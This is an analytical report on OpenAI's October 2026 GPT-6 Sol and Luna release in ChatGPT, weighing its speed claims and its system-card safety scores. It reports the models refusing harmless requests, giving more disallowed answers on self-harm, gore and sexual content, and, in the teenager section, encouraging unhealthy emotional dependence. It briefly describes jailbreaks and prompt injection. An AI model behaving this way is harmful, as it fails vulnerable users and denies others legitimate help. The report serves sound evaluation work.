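# OpenAI's claims of faster answers and stronger safety for GPT-6 in ChatGPT

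## What OpenAI released in October 2026 and what it claimed

ChatGPT is the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. In its best-known part, Chat, a user types a question and reads an answer. Two other parts, Work and Codex, are for longer jobs. In Work the model can prepare a spreadsheet or operate a web browser, and in Codex it writes and reviews software. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI began to replace the language models behind Chat with versions of GPT-6, its newest generation, and introduced a new way of presenting their answers, called Intelligent UI (for "user interface"). OpenAI said that the new version answered faster. According to the press, OpenAI also said that it was safer. The meaning of both claims depends on what the new models are being compared with.

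### The rollout

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans began to receive GPT-6 Sol on 7 October, and users on Free and Go began to receive GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, the next day. *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 and 'Intelligent UI' in ChatGPT* (Levytam, 2026) describes this as paid tiers first and Free and Go second, which is slightly inaccurate because Go is also a paid plan. Some users will have seen the change later, because both dates mark the start of a rollout and access in Enterprise workspaces also depended on the administrator's settings.

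With Intelligent UI, an answer can mix text with diagrams, side-by-side comparisons and small tools that work inside the conversation. Someone who asks for help with a roast dinner might get a planner that adjusts quantities to the number of guests, and someone who asks how to share a restaurant bill might get a bill splitter to type the amounts into. OpenAI had added interactive flashcards on 22 September, but users had to ask for them. With the October release, the model can choose the format itself, including plain text where that works best. Because these answers can include working software, OpenAI has more to check than their wording.

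The release did not change every model in ChatGPT. OpenAI stated that the models behind Work and Codex "aren't changing with this release". In Chat, the Pro reasoning option continued to run on GPT-6 Astra, a larger-budget model, without Intelligent UI. Subscribers who choose Pro are therefore not using either of the October models, so claims about those models don't automatically apply to the answers they get.

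The other options in Chat run from Instant, which uses the least reasoning, to Extra High. They control how much working the model produces for itself before and during an answer. Reasoning takes time, so a fair speed test has to compare models on the same setting. A new model on Instant would probably answer faster than an old model on Extra High, even if the two were equally fast on the same setting. In older comparisons, "Instant" may refer to a model rather than a setting, because it was part of the name GPT-5.5 Instant until August 2026.

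### Sol, Luna and the months

In a name such as GPT-6 Sol, the number gives the generation and the second word gives the model's grade within that generation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) described Sol as the "new flagship model", Terra as "a capable lower-cost option", and Luna as the "fastest and most cost-efficient model".

GPT-6 changed that order by adding a new grade, Astra, above Sol. Prices for software developers indicate roughly how far apart the grades are. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists a million tokens of input (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes) at $10 for Astra, $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 10 cents for GPT-6 Luna. A Plus subscriber whose Chat moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol therefore went from the top grade of one generation to a middle grade of the next. A Free user's old and new models both came from the cheapest grade.

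OpenAI gives the same name to different models. In August it put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into Chat while Work and Codex kept the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which accompanied that update, distinguishes the models "by their month of release". GPT-6 Sol and Luna first appeared in Work and Codex on 22 September, when OpenAI noted that they were "separate from the models available in Chat". The October versions, which OpenAI tuned for conversation, have the same names as the September ones, so the month is the only safe way to tell them apart.

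| Date in 2026 | Models | Where people could use them |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | August GPT-5.6 Sol and August GPT-5.6 Luna | Chat, in place of GPT-5.5 Instant |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations at first, then the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans |
| 22 September | September GPT-6 Sol and September GPT-6 Luna | Work and Codex |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | Work and Codex |
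| 7 and 8 October | October GPT-6 Sol and October GPT-6 Luna | Chat, in place of the August models |

For Chat users, the natural baseline is the August models, which the October models replaced. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) described the August Sol as "more reliable with facts". Paying users got a slider for how much thought went into each response, and free users got a button for harder questions. Any claimed improvement over the August models therefore covers only two months of progress, starting from a version that OpenAI had just described as an improvement.

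Comparing the October models with the September ones, which share their name and generation, would give some indication of what changed when OpenAI adapted GPT-6 for conversation. It would not show whether the service had improved for Chat users, because they never had the September models in Chat.

GPT-6.1 Sol is easy to confuse with all of these. It came out eight days before the October release, but Chat received GPT-6 Sol, so a paying user could have GPT-6 Sol in Chat and GPT-6.1 Sol in Work at the same time. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. Results for the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models are poor evidence about what OpenAI put into Chat in October.

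### What OpenAI said about speed

OpenAI announced the release in a post titled *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone*. In a one-line summary of the post, OpenAI described GPT-6 as "delivering faster responses with visuals and interactive experiences", but did not say how much faster or compared with which older model. It probably meant that answers in Chat come faster than they did the week before, which would make the August models the baseline.

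The summary also does not make clear whether faster responses start sooner, finish sooner, or both. OpenAI gave more detail in the release notes entry for 7 October, where it wrote that GPT-6 can "begin answering while it continues to think or use tools" and then add further findings without another prompt. The stated benefit is that "you can start reading before the full answer is ready".

Suppose, as an invented example, that a question needs twenty seconds of searching and thinking. If the model holds back its answer until the work is complete, the user sees nothing for twenty seconds. If it writes an opening after four seconds and adds to it as results come in, most users would reasonably call that faster, even though the complete answer may still take twenty seconds or longer. The mechanism therefore supports a claim that answers begin sooner, but doesn't by itself show that they finish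 sooner. It may also affect quality, because an opening written before the search is over may need correcting.

Neither of these statements is a measurement. The separate claim that answers begin 44% sooner can at least be tested, once it is clear which models, settings and questions the figure is based on.

OpenAI also called other GPT-6 models "faster" during the same weeks, but against different baselines. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI's post of 22 September, described bringing Astra's advances to "faster, more affordable models". The phrase compares them with Astra, a much more expensive model that most Chat users had never used, so it cannot support a claim that Chat became quicker in October. On 16 October, nine days after the main release, OpenAI listed "faster responses" for GPT-6 Pro in the Chat tab, an option available to eligible Pro users. The same update let several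 agents work on parts of a task in parallel. OpenAI gave no number or baseline for this claim either, although the comparison is probably with an earlier form of GPT-6 Pro.

OpenAI sometimes makes speed claims that an outsider could check. Its launch post *GPT-6 Astra* gives the time per task for that model and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and states that the timings came from simulations. Simulated timings may not match what users experience, but the comparison is specific enough to dispute, unlike the claim of "faster responses".

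### What OpenAI said about safety

The phrase "stronger safety" comes from a newspaper article, *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* (Kanchwala, 2026), which summarised the release by writing that OpenAI "says it offers faster responses and stronger safety". OpenAI mentioned speed but not safety in the one-line summary of its announcement and in the release notes for 7 October. There is no particular reason to doubt that the claim came from OpenAI, but "stronger" is the reporter's condensed wording. The phrase has no baseline and leaves unclear which kind of safety got stronger.

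*GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) instead led with the ability to build more visual responses. Wheatley's (2026) headline, *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, has the same emphasis and presents the improvement as an established fact. These articles appeared by 8 October, when Free and Go users were only starting to get the new model. They are good evidence of what OpenAI announced but weak evidence of how the models perform.

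OpenAI had also made a broader claim about the GPT-6 family, calling Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means roughly that the model does what its users and developers intend. In the September post, OpenAI then said it had trained Sol and Luna with "similar methods", carrying over Astra's advances in alignment, among other things. The October versions belong to the same family, which gives some reason to expect them to behave well. But OpenAI tuned them for a different use, and further training can change how a model behaves, so the October versions need to be tested themselves.

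Developers report such tests in a system card, which they publish with a model to describe its safety testing and safeguards. OpenAI described its July card as "a detailed report of the work we did to understand and mitigate" the model's risks. A card may also record how OpenAI classes a model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm. In July, for example, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and said it had added safeguards to each.

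OpenAI published a card for the October models on the day the rollout began: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with the subtitle "October 2026 update". Its headings show how many different things "safety" covers:

- whether answers to difficult requests stay within OpenAI's content rules, with separate tests for users under 18 and for images
- resistance to jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make the model break its rules, and to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file try to redirect it
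- the quality of answers about physical and mental health
- hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model presents as fact
- whether the model obeys restrictions and is honest with users, for instance when its search tool is broken

A model can improve on one of these and get worse on another. It can also improve for adults but get worse for teenagers, or improve in its Sol version but not in Luna. The phrase "stronger safety" doesn't distinguish between these cases, so judging the claim requires going through each test and checking which older model the score is compared with.

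OpenAI decides what goes into the system card and does much of the testing itself. Outsiders sometimes contribute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

Cards can also change after publication. When OpenAI released the September Sol and Luna, it covered them in an appendix to Astra's card. The same day, it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health answers, because it had found a misconfiguration in the earlier runs. The correction is to OpenAI's credit, but it is also a reason to treat the numbers in a launch-day card as provisional.

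## How much sooner answers begin

According to OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Instant starts to answer questions that need a web search after a wait that is on average 44% shorter than with GPT-5.6 Instant. *GPT-6向所有用户开放，ChatGPT交互升级* (杨 [Yang], 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives this figure and a vaguer result for harder tasks. Both results cover only the wait before an answer begins, not the time it takes to complete.

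### What the 44% covers

The comparison rightly keeps the reasoning setting the same, but the names are a little ambiguous because Yang doesn't specify whether the models were Sol or Luna. In August, OpenAI began using a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both Instant answers and deeper reasoning on the Plus and Pro plans. So "GPT-5.6 Instant" most likely means the August GPT-5.6 Sol with the slider at its lowest position, and "GPT-6 Instant" means the October GPT-6 Sol at the same position. If so, the figure describes the improvement for paying users. Free users moved from one Luna model to another, and their improvement could be larger or smaller.

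The choice of questions matters more. To answer a question about tonight's weather or this week's train strikes, the model has to decide what to search for, wait for the results and read them. Yang explains that reasoning models have usually had to finish all of this before answering. An early start can therefore remove the most waiting time on questions that need a search. I wouldn't expect the same saving when someone asks for the past tense of "swim", which needs no search.

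The figure also doesn't show why answers begin sooner. The model might write an opening before the search is over, it might deliberate less, or OpenAI might have made the search tool faster. Users would notice a shorter wait in each case, but the answer would normally also finish sooner only if the model deliberated less or the search tool was faster.

Yang gives only the average, not the waits in seconds, the number of questions, the test dates, the spread of the results or a figure for questions that need no search. Without the waits in seconds, it is hard to tell how much the change matters. A 44% cut to a ten-second wait is a clear improvement, but few people would notice the same percentage cut to a half-second wait.

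Without the spread of wait times, it is also unclear how many users benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten answers each used to take 5 seconds to begin. If five still take 5 seconds and the other five now take 0.6, the average wait falls by 44% to 2.8 seconds, although half the answers begin no sooner. The average would be the same if all ten took 2.8 seconds. Search times vary a lot with the question, so the actual pattern seems more likely to fall between these extremes.

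The word "average" is also ambiguous. If the wait drops from 2 seconds to 1 for one question and from 10 seconds to 9 for another, the average wait falls from 6 seconds to 5, or by 17%. But the individual reductions are 50% and 10%, which average 30%. Both figures are legitimate summaries of the same test, and the second gives more weight to questions that were already quick.

It would also help to know what OpenAI counted as the start of an answer. If an opening such as "Let me check the latest forecast" counts, a developer can shorten the measured wait without giving users any information sooner. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. Measuring the wait until the first sentence that addresses the question would rule it out.

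The result for harder tasks comes from an internal evaluation of everyday agent tasks, in which the model carries out several steps for the user. According to Yang, GPT-6 on Extra High, the highest setting, took about as long to begin answering as GPT-5.6 did on Medium, and it scored higher overall than GPT-5.6 on Extra High. But GPT-6 can start answering before it has finished thinking, so the result doesn't establish that it completes these tasks as quickly as GPT-5.6 did on Medium.

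### First words and finished answers

Three measurements often go under the name of speed. *Time to first token* is the delay between sending a question and seeing the first piece of the answer. *Output speed* is the rate at which the model writes once it has started, usually in tokens per second. *Total time* runs from sending the question to the end of the answer. They are related roughly as follows:

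total time = time to first token + (tokens in the answer ÷ output speed) + any pauses along the way

A model that starts answering before its research is over may have to stop partway through and wait for results. This makes the pauses more important than they were when the model finished its research first and could write straight through.

The table shows what a 44% shorter initial wait could mean for the total. All the numbers are invented and in seconds.

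| Case | First words | Pauses | Writing | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| New model, otherwise the same | 2.8 | 0 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| New model, search still running after the opening | 2.8 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| New model, longer answer | 2.8 | 0 | 13.0 | 15.8 |

OpenAI's 44% figure is compatible with the second, third and last rows. In the second row, the whole answer arrives about 15% sooner. In the third, the total time is unchanged because the wait has only moved from before the answer to the middle of it. In the last, the answer begins sooner but ends later than before.

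An early start can still help, because people read while the text arrives. Time to first token is a reasonable measure for someone who gets what they need from the first two sentences and may not care when the last one appears. It is a poor measure for someone who wants to copy a complete packing list into an email, because they have to wait for the end.

A shorter answer can finish sooner even if the model is no faster. When OpenAI introduced the August models, it showed two replies to a question about whether a cyclist in San Francisco would stay dry riding to the beach. GPT-5.5 Instant wrote around 170 words, with separate points on rain, wind and temperature. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer than 70 and added a weather display. At the same output speed, the shorter text would take less than half as long to write. The August models were thus already tuned for brevity, so the October models may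 have had less time to save by shortening answers.

Different models also lead in output speed and in latency (here, the delay before a response). Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of their developers, reports the two separately. In July 2026, its *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Mercury 2 as having the highest output speed, at 939 tokens per second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as having the lowest latency, at 0.35 seconds. None of the top four models for output speed was among the top four for latency.

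OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra does give simulated timings for whole tasks on OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reported about 40 minutes per task and a score of 72.6% for Astra, compared with about 75 minutes and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Similar figures for web-search questions in Chat would resolve most of the uncertainty about the 44%.

### How an interactive answer appears early

Intelligent UI makes the problem harder because an answer may now include something that has to be built before anyone can use it, such as a map or a calculator. If ChatGPT showed it only once the model had written all of it, users could see an empty space for much of the answer. According to Yang, OpenAI gave the model interface components that can appear in stages, and tools that process its output so that the interface appears while the model is still writing.

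The components form a library of ready-made parts, such as buttons, forms and charts. Instead of writing the code for a chart, the model can name the chart and supply the labels and values. The processing tool acts as a compiler, translating the model's written description into something the ChatGPT app can draw. The library also affects what a generated tool can do, which matters for safety.

An ordinary compiler usually expects a complete file. A streaming compiler works with whatever has arrived so far. Yang doesn't describe OpenAI's version in detail, but for a road trip with a map of stops, one of Yang's examples, such a system would probably work roughly like this:

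1. The model decides that a map would help and writes the name of the map component.
2. The compiler recognises the name and the app draws an empty map, before the model has listed a single stop.
3. The model writes the first stop, with its place and a short note. As soon as that entry is complete, the compiler passes it on and a pin appears.
4. Further pins appear one by one, while the compiler holds back any entry that is only half written.
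5. The model adds the remaining text and controls, and the answer is finished.

The ready-made parts may save some writing, but the compiler and the gradual display mainly change when the user sees what the model has already written. None of these steps makes the model write faster, so if it needs twelve seconds to write everything, the last pin still arrives after twelve seconds.

How useful the early display is depends on what the model is building. A map with three of its eight pins is already informative, and so is a comparison that fills up row by row. But a savings calculator may show its title and first box after three seconds, and if the model writes the formula last, users can't calculate anything until the end. For tools like this, the relevant measure is the time until the tool works, which neither time to first token nor the time until the first box appears captures.

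Yang reports that OpenAI trained the model to judge how to arrange information, when interaction is needed and when text is enough. Answering in text where possible could save more time than the compiler does, since a one-line answer needs no interface. It is unclear whether the answers behind the 44% figure included interactive elements, or whether an empty map would have counted as the start of an answer.

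### Independent timings

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published timings of the October models in Chat. To measure the improvement, a tester needed to put a set of questions to the August models before OpenAI replaced them, note when each answer began and ended, and repeat the questions on the same setting after 7 October. A reviewer who tries only the new version can say that it feels quick, but not how much faster it is than the old one.

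Most independent measurements use the API, the interface through which software developers send requests to a model from their own programs. The results can differ greatly from what a ChatGPT user sees. Blanco (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol*, checked a blogger's claim that this model starts responding in under 100 milliseconds, and found that Artificial Analysis had measured 129.5 seconds to first token through OpenAI's API, more than a thousand times as long. Blanco's summary describes the measurement as "up to" 129 seconds, which suggests a high reasoning setting where the model thinks for a long time before it writes. The measurement is evidence against 100 milliseconds as a general figure, but it doesn't show how long users wait on Instant.

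Even with the same model and setting, speed depends on how OpenAI runs the model. OpenAI sells a Fast mode in the API that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* describes a further tier, Ultrafast, which uses hardware from the chip company Cerebras. It runs the same model up to 14 times faster than standard processing and writes up to 750 tokens per second. If both maximums refer to the same conditions, standard processing produces about 54 tokens per second. A 540-token answer (about 400 English words) would then take ten seconds to write on the standard tier and less than one second on Ultrafast.

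I doubt that API response times are much use for estimating response times in Chat. ChatGPT users don't choose between these tiers, and an API test doesn't show which speed they get. ChatGPT also adds steps, such as searching the web and displaying the interface, and its servers may be busier at certain hours. The software around a model can affect speed considerably. Alongside Astra, OpenAI updated the software that Codex uses to operate a computer, and said the two together made tasks about 1.9 times faster.

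The model tested often differs from the one in Chat, too. The August GPT-5.6 Sol was available only in Chat, so an API test of "GPT-5.6 Sol" measured a different version. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) appeared on 29 September, before the October models existed in Chat. By 17 November the firm was testing another model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

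### Whether interactive answers use more tokens

These outside tests are more useful for judging token use, which affects the total time because every extra token takes time to write. The evidence for GPT-6 is mixed. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra needed only a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks in Codex, but this result comes from a more expensive model doing a different kind of work.

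Costs give a rough indication of how much the September GPT-6 Sol writes. At the highest effort setting, Artificial Analysis put its cost per task at $1.05, against $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had halved the price per token between the two, which alone would bring $1.99 down to about $1.00. The newer model therefore probably used about as many tokens per task as the older one. This gives no reason to think that GPT-6 Sol finishes sooner by writing less. The token comparison is only an estimate, since costs also depend on how much text the model reads. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, wrote 10 to 30% more tokens than GPT-6 Sol but cost 31% less per task, partly because of a bigger discount on text the system had already processed.

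None of this covers Intelligent UI, and OpenAI hasn't said whether interactive answers use more tokens than plain ones. They could use more, because a form with labels, limits and a formula takes more tokens than a sentence stating the result, and the model may write the explanation as well. They could also use fewer, because a chart can replace several paragraphs, and naming a ready-made component takes far fewer tokens than programming one. The reply to the cyclist, which predates Intelligent UI, shows that an answer with a visual element, in this case a weather display, can use fewer words.

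A fairly small increase in answer length would cancel out the earlier start. In the invented example above, the new model began 2.2 seconds sooner. At 54 tokens per second, it would generate about 120 additional tokens in that time, which is not many for a working calculator with labelled boxes. The user might still prefer the calculator, particularly if it replaces three follow-up questions. In that case the fairest comparison would be the time until the user has solved the problem, which neither OpenAI's 44% nor the API tests measure.

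## OpenAI's tests with difficult single prompts, for adults and teenagers

On OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts, the October models did worse than the August models in several categories. The news site Implicator reported this on 8 October 2026, and Yang also wrote that results on some content-safety tests had got worse. The October scores for teenagers below come from Implicator's report and cover only some of the categories. They still show that OpenAI's claim of "stronger safety" doesn't hold for every kind of content, and that the biggest problem may be how ChatGPT talks to teenagers who are becoming attached to it.

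### How the tests work

The tests, which OpenAI calls Production Benchmarks, use conversations that represent hard cases from real use of ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced them because recent models did so well on its older tests that those were no longer very useful for measuring progress.

The model receives a conversation that ends with a message from the user and writes one answer. A grader then checks the answer for anything that OpenAI's policy for that category disallows. The safe-completion score is the share of answers that pass, so a score of 0.95 means 5 answers in 100 failed. In August OpenAI still called this measure "not_unsafe". By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called it the safe completion rate and applied it to the model's actions as well as its words.

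The model answers only once, but the conversation before its answer can be long. In November 2025 OpenAI said its tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm were typically very long conversations in which past models had already behaved badly. A new model might take over a conversation in which an earlier model told a lonely user that it missed them. The test measures whether the new model continues that behaviour. It can't measure how the new model would have behaved from the start, which OpenAI examines separately with simulated conversations.

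A model can pass without refusing. If a user asks for a description of a battlefield injury for a horror story, the model would normally be counted as safe if it declined or if it wrote the scene without the most graphic details. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so the score doesn't measure whether the model is useful.

The grader is a language model, as OpenAI explained in October 2025. This makes it practical to grade large numbers of answers, but it can misread a joke or apply a rule too literally. OpenAI's defence of one of the October results is that the grader made this kind of mistake.

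In August, OpenAI ran all its safety tests on the lowest reasoning settings available to users, such as Instant, to reflect "the vast majority of usage". The scores may not carry over to the Extra High setting, where the model has more time to apply the rules it learned in training. OpenAI also tests the model without the system-level safeguards that can stop a bad answer before it reaches the user, so a ChatGPT user would not necessarily have seen the answers that failed.

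OpenAI says that the error rates don't represent average use, and this is clearly right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 10,000 is as difficult as those in the test, and that the model fails 10% of them. Difficult conversations would produce one failure in every 100,000 conversations, but someone who applied the 10% error rate to all conversations would expect 10,000.

OpenAI has to look at ordinary conversations to find out how often failures occur in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviewed OpenAI's July card in *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, welcomed its inclusion of a figure for production traffic next to the difficult prompts. He argued that, for most categories, typical performance matters more than what a model does when someone pushes it.

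OpenAI's choice of prompts also tends to favor new models in comparisons, because it built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. If a teacher gives two equally good students only the questions that the first one got wrong last year, the second will look better. A new model that does worse on these tests therefore does so despite a small advantage, at least over the older models whose failures OpenAI used. It is unclear whether those included the August models.

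### Results for adults

The table shows the August scores for adults alongside those of the model ChatGPT used before August. It also lists the categories in which the October models reportedly scored lower than their August counterparts.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | August GPT-5.6 Sol | August GPT-5.6 Luna | Reported October regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 | none |
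| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 | none |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 | none |
| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.965 | none |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 | Sol and Luna |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 | Luna |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 | Luna |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 | none |

The two models had very different August baselines, so a regression does not mean the same thing for both. In gore, August Luna had the best score of the six models OpenAI compared, going back to GPT-5.3 Instant, which gave its October successor an unusually high score to match.

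Sol's record, by contrast, looks better than it is because October Sol is compared with a fairly weak baseline. August Sol scored lower than its predecessor on gore and sexual content, the two categories in which OpenAI found a statistically significant difference, meaning one too large to put down to chance. October Sol could show "no regression" from August Sol in both categories and still be worse than the model that paying users had in June.

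Self-harm is the more serious case because the score fell for both models. GPT-5.5 Instant had improved quickly in this category, from 0.844 at first to 0.875 after an update in May and 0.937 after another in June. Its failures on the test fell from about 16 in 100 to about 6, and the August models roughly held that level. The direction of the October change alone doesn't show how much of this progress was lost. A drop of one point would leave most of it in place, while a drop of six points would return the score to its May level.

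Some of the test sets seem to be small, so small differences in score deserve little weight. In extremism, the six models got only three different scores, 0.906, 0.925 and 0.943, which is what a set of 53 conversations would produce with five, four and three failures. If the set is that size, August Sol's apparent decline from 0.943 to 0.906 reflects only two more failed answers, and OpenAI was right to treat it as no real difference.

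People also disagree about how bad some of these failures are. Mowshowitz doesn't object to gore if an adult user wants it, but treats the score as a warning sign, because if a developer can't control gore, something else may be going wrong. Mowshowitz also thought that slightly more sexual content for adults was probably an improvement. I think that view is defensible when a horror writer gets a bloodier scene than OpenAI's policy permits, but it doesn't extend to self-harm, where the user may be in danger.

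The results were better for some of the most serious risks. 鲍 (Bao), in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reported that Sol's score for safely refusing prompts about severe biological and chemical threats rose from 0.954 to 0.980, cutting failures from 4.6% to 2.0%. Its score rose from 0.945 to 0.971 on prompts about dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Luna also improved, and both models' cybersecurity scores were about the same as GPT-5.6's.

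According to Bao, OpenAI had updated its safety training data for cyberattacks, biological threats and violence. The reported gains in biology and chemistry are consistent with that update, and the regressions are in areas it didn't cover. This doesn't prove that the new training caused either result, but it suggests a narrower and more accurate version of OpenAI's claim, which is that the October models became safer against some forms of serious misuse and less reliable with some sensitive personal content.

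### Requests that include images

OpenAI runs similar tests in which the user combines text with a picture. Either part can look harmless without the other. For example, "how do I get more of this?" is harmless with a photo of a cake, but may not be with a photo of the user's self-inflicted wound.

The August models scored lowest here on self-harm and extremism. On images related to self-harm, OpenAI reported 0.923 for Sol and 0.909 for Luna, compared with 0.938 for the June model. On extremism, Sol scored 0.950 and Luna 0.930, down from the June model's 0.982. OpenAI called Luna's result a minor regression of low statistical significance. Both models scored above 0.98 on hateful and erotic material.

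OpenAI's October card also includes image tests, and these August scores are the right baseline for them. Astra's scores are a poor baseline because Astra is a different model. OpenAI found that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with images, except for a drop on hate that was not statistically significant.

### Fewer refusals of harmless requests

Implicator also reported OpenAI's claim that the October models refuse harmless requests less often. Many harmless requests sound alarming, such as a nurse's question about the symptoms of an overdose or a student's question about how an extremist group recruits. If ChatGPT refuses to answer, these people lose useful information and nobody is safer. Such requests are probably far more common than dangerous ones, so a modest reduction in refusals could help many users.

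But a developer can reduce refusals by making a model more permissive, which also lets more dangerous requests through. The real achievement is to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately. OpenAI reported that Astra was a Pareto improvement over earlier models, meaning that it did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. According to OpenAI, Astra handled harmful requests more safely, refused fewer harmless ones, and was less prone to excessive or judgemental caveats.

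The same isn't true of the October models in every category. If October Luna refuses fewer harmless requests but also produces more disallowed answers about self-harm, gore and sex, it may have become more permissive in these areas. Sol may also have become more permissive about self-harm. Refusal rates for each category would help to show whether this happened. If most of the reduction in refusals came from, say, chemistry homework, it would have little to do with the lower self-harm score.

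### Results for teenagers

Since August, OpenAI has published separate scores for users under 18. The rules for these users are stricter than for adults in some areas, including sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods such as alcohol. OpenAI says it also trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships.

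The largest October drop that Implicator reported was in emotional reliance. OpenAI created a test for this in October 2025 to check for answers that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. Suppose a 15-year-old writes that talking to ChatGPT is easier than talking to friends. A good answer could be warm and still suggest contacting one of those friends, while a bad one might agree that the friends don't really understand.

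| Under-18 test | Model | August score | October score | August failures | October failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Sol | 0.921 | 0.770 | 7.9% | 23.0% | 2.9 |
| Emotional reliance | Luna | 0.927 | 0.734 | 7.3% | 26.6% | 3.6 |
| Sexual content | Luna | 0.984 | 0.904 | 1.6% | 9.6% | 6.0 |

The failure rate is one minus the score. It makes the change easier to see, because scores of 0.984 and 0.904 both look high, but the failure rates are 1.6% for August Luna and 9.6% for October Luna. On this set of prompts, October Luna gave six times as many disallowed answers as August Luna.

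The sixfold ratio applies to prompts that OpenAI selected for their difficulty, and the models may behave identically on ordinary ones. The test also leaves out at least one safeguard. The ratio therefore doesn't show that teenagers now see six times as much sexual content in ChatGPT.

Ratios can also mislead because the same increase looks larger when the starting number is small. Luna's failures on sexual content rose sixfold, which is 8 more per 100 prompts. Its failures on emotional reliance rose less than fourfold, but that is 19 more per 100. If the two kinds of failure were equally harmful and the two kinds of prompt equally common, emotional reliance would be the bigger problem.

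A rough check using the published scores suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop in emotional reliance scores. August Sol scored 0.921 and August Luna scored 0.927. Two models with different scores on the same set must differ by at least one answer, so one answer can be worth at most about 0.007, and the set probably contains 140 answers or more. On a set of 140, Sol's failures would have risen from about 11 to 32 and Luna's from about 10 to 37. Chance would rarely produce increases that large, and it would be even less likely to explain the drop if the set were bigger.

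A change in the test is also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI warns that graders and datasets change over time, and that its scores for older models can shift slightly from one card to the next. But the scores in Implicator's report for the August models match, to three decimal places, those OpenAI published in August. If OpenAI had rerun those models with a new grader or new prompts, the scores would probably have changed slightly.

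The drop is more surprising because OpenAI reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including emotional reliance. OpenAI also said that it had built new protections for teenagers into Astra's training. According to Yang, the October models inherited some of Astra's safety improvements. The improvement in emotional reliance either didn't carry over or was lost later. Tuning the models to be pleasant in conversation may have made them more affectionate as a side effect, but the scores aren't enough to confirm this.

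On the test for sexual content, GPT-5.5 Instant first scored 0.888, and an update in May raised its score to 0.958. October Luna scored 0.904, back near the original score. Luna is the model on the Free plan, which is probably where many teenagers use ChatGPT.

The August results were weaker in some of the other categories:

- On age-restricted goods, services and dangerous challenges, August Sol scored 0.865 and August Luna 0.857. Both were well above the June model's 0.725, but about one answer in seven still failed.
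- On gore, they scored 0.872 and 0.867, against 0.832 in June.
- On eating disorders, they scored 0.808 and 0.810, up from 0.635. This was the lowest-scoring category in August.

The August models did well on emotional reliance. The October models' scores in that category were lower than any of the August results for teenagers, even those for eating disorders.

### How well OpenAI's explanations hold up

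OpenAI has given three replies to the lower scores, according to Implicator. The most general is that the violations were borderline but generally safe. This could well be true, because the score counts a slightly too graphic sentence and a dangerous instruction as one failure each. It can therefore fall a long way even if none of the failures is serious.

However, the August models' failures may have been borderline too. For the reply to be reassuring, OpenAI would need to grade the severity of both generations' failures in the same way, ideally with reviewers who don't know which model wrote each answer. If serious failures stayed flat and only minor ones increased, the increase would be little cause for concern. The reply also calls the score itself into question, because if answers that break the policy are generally safe, either the policy or the grader is stricter than it needs to be.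 That would have lowered the August scores too.

In its second reply, about emotional reliance, OpenAI says that the grader overreacts to nicknames that users asked for. For example, if a user asks ChatGPT to call them "champ" or "sunshine" and it does, the grader could mistake the friendly name for a sign of an unhealthy bond.

A strict grader alone can't explain the drop, though, because it was presumably just as strict with the August models, which scored above 0.92. The October models would also have to use such nicknames more often, which they might if they are better at remembering and following personal requests. But nicknames would have to account for about 15 more failures per 100 answers for Sol and 19 for Luna, which seems like a lot unless requests for nicknames are very common in the test set.

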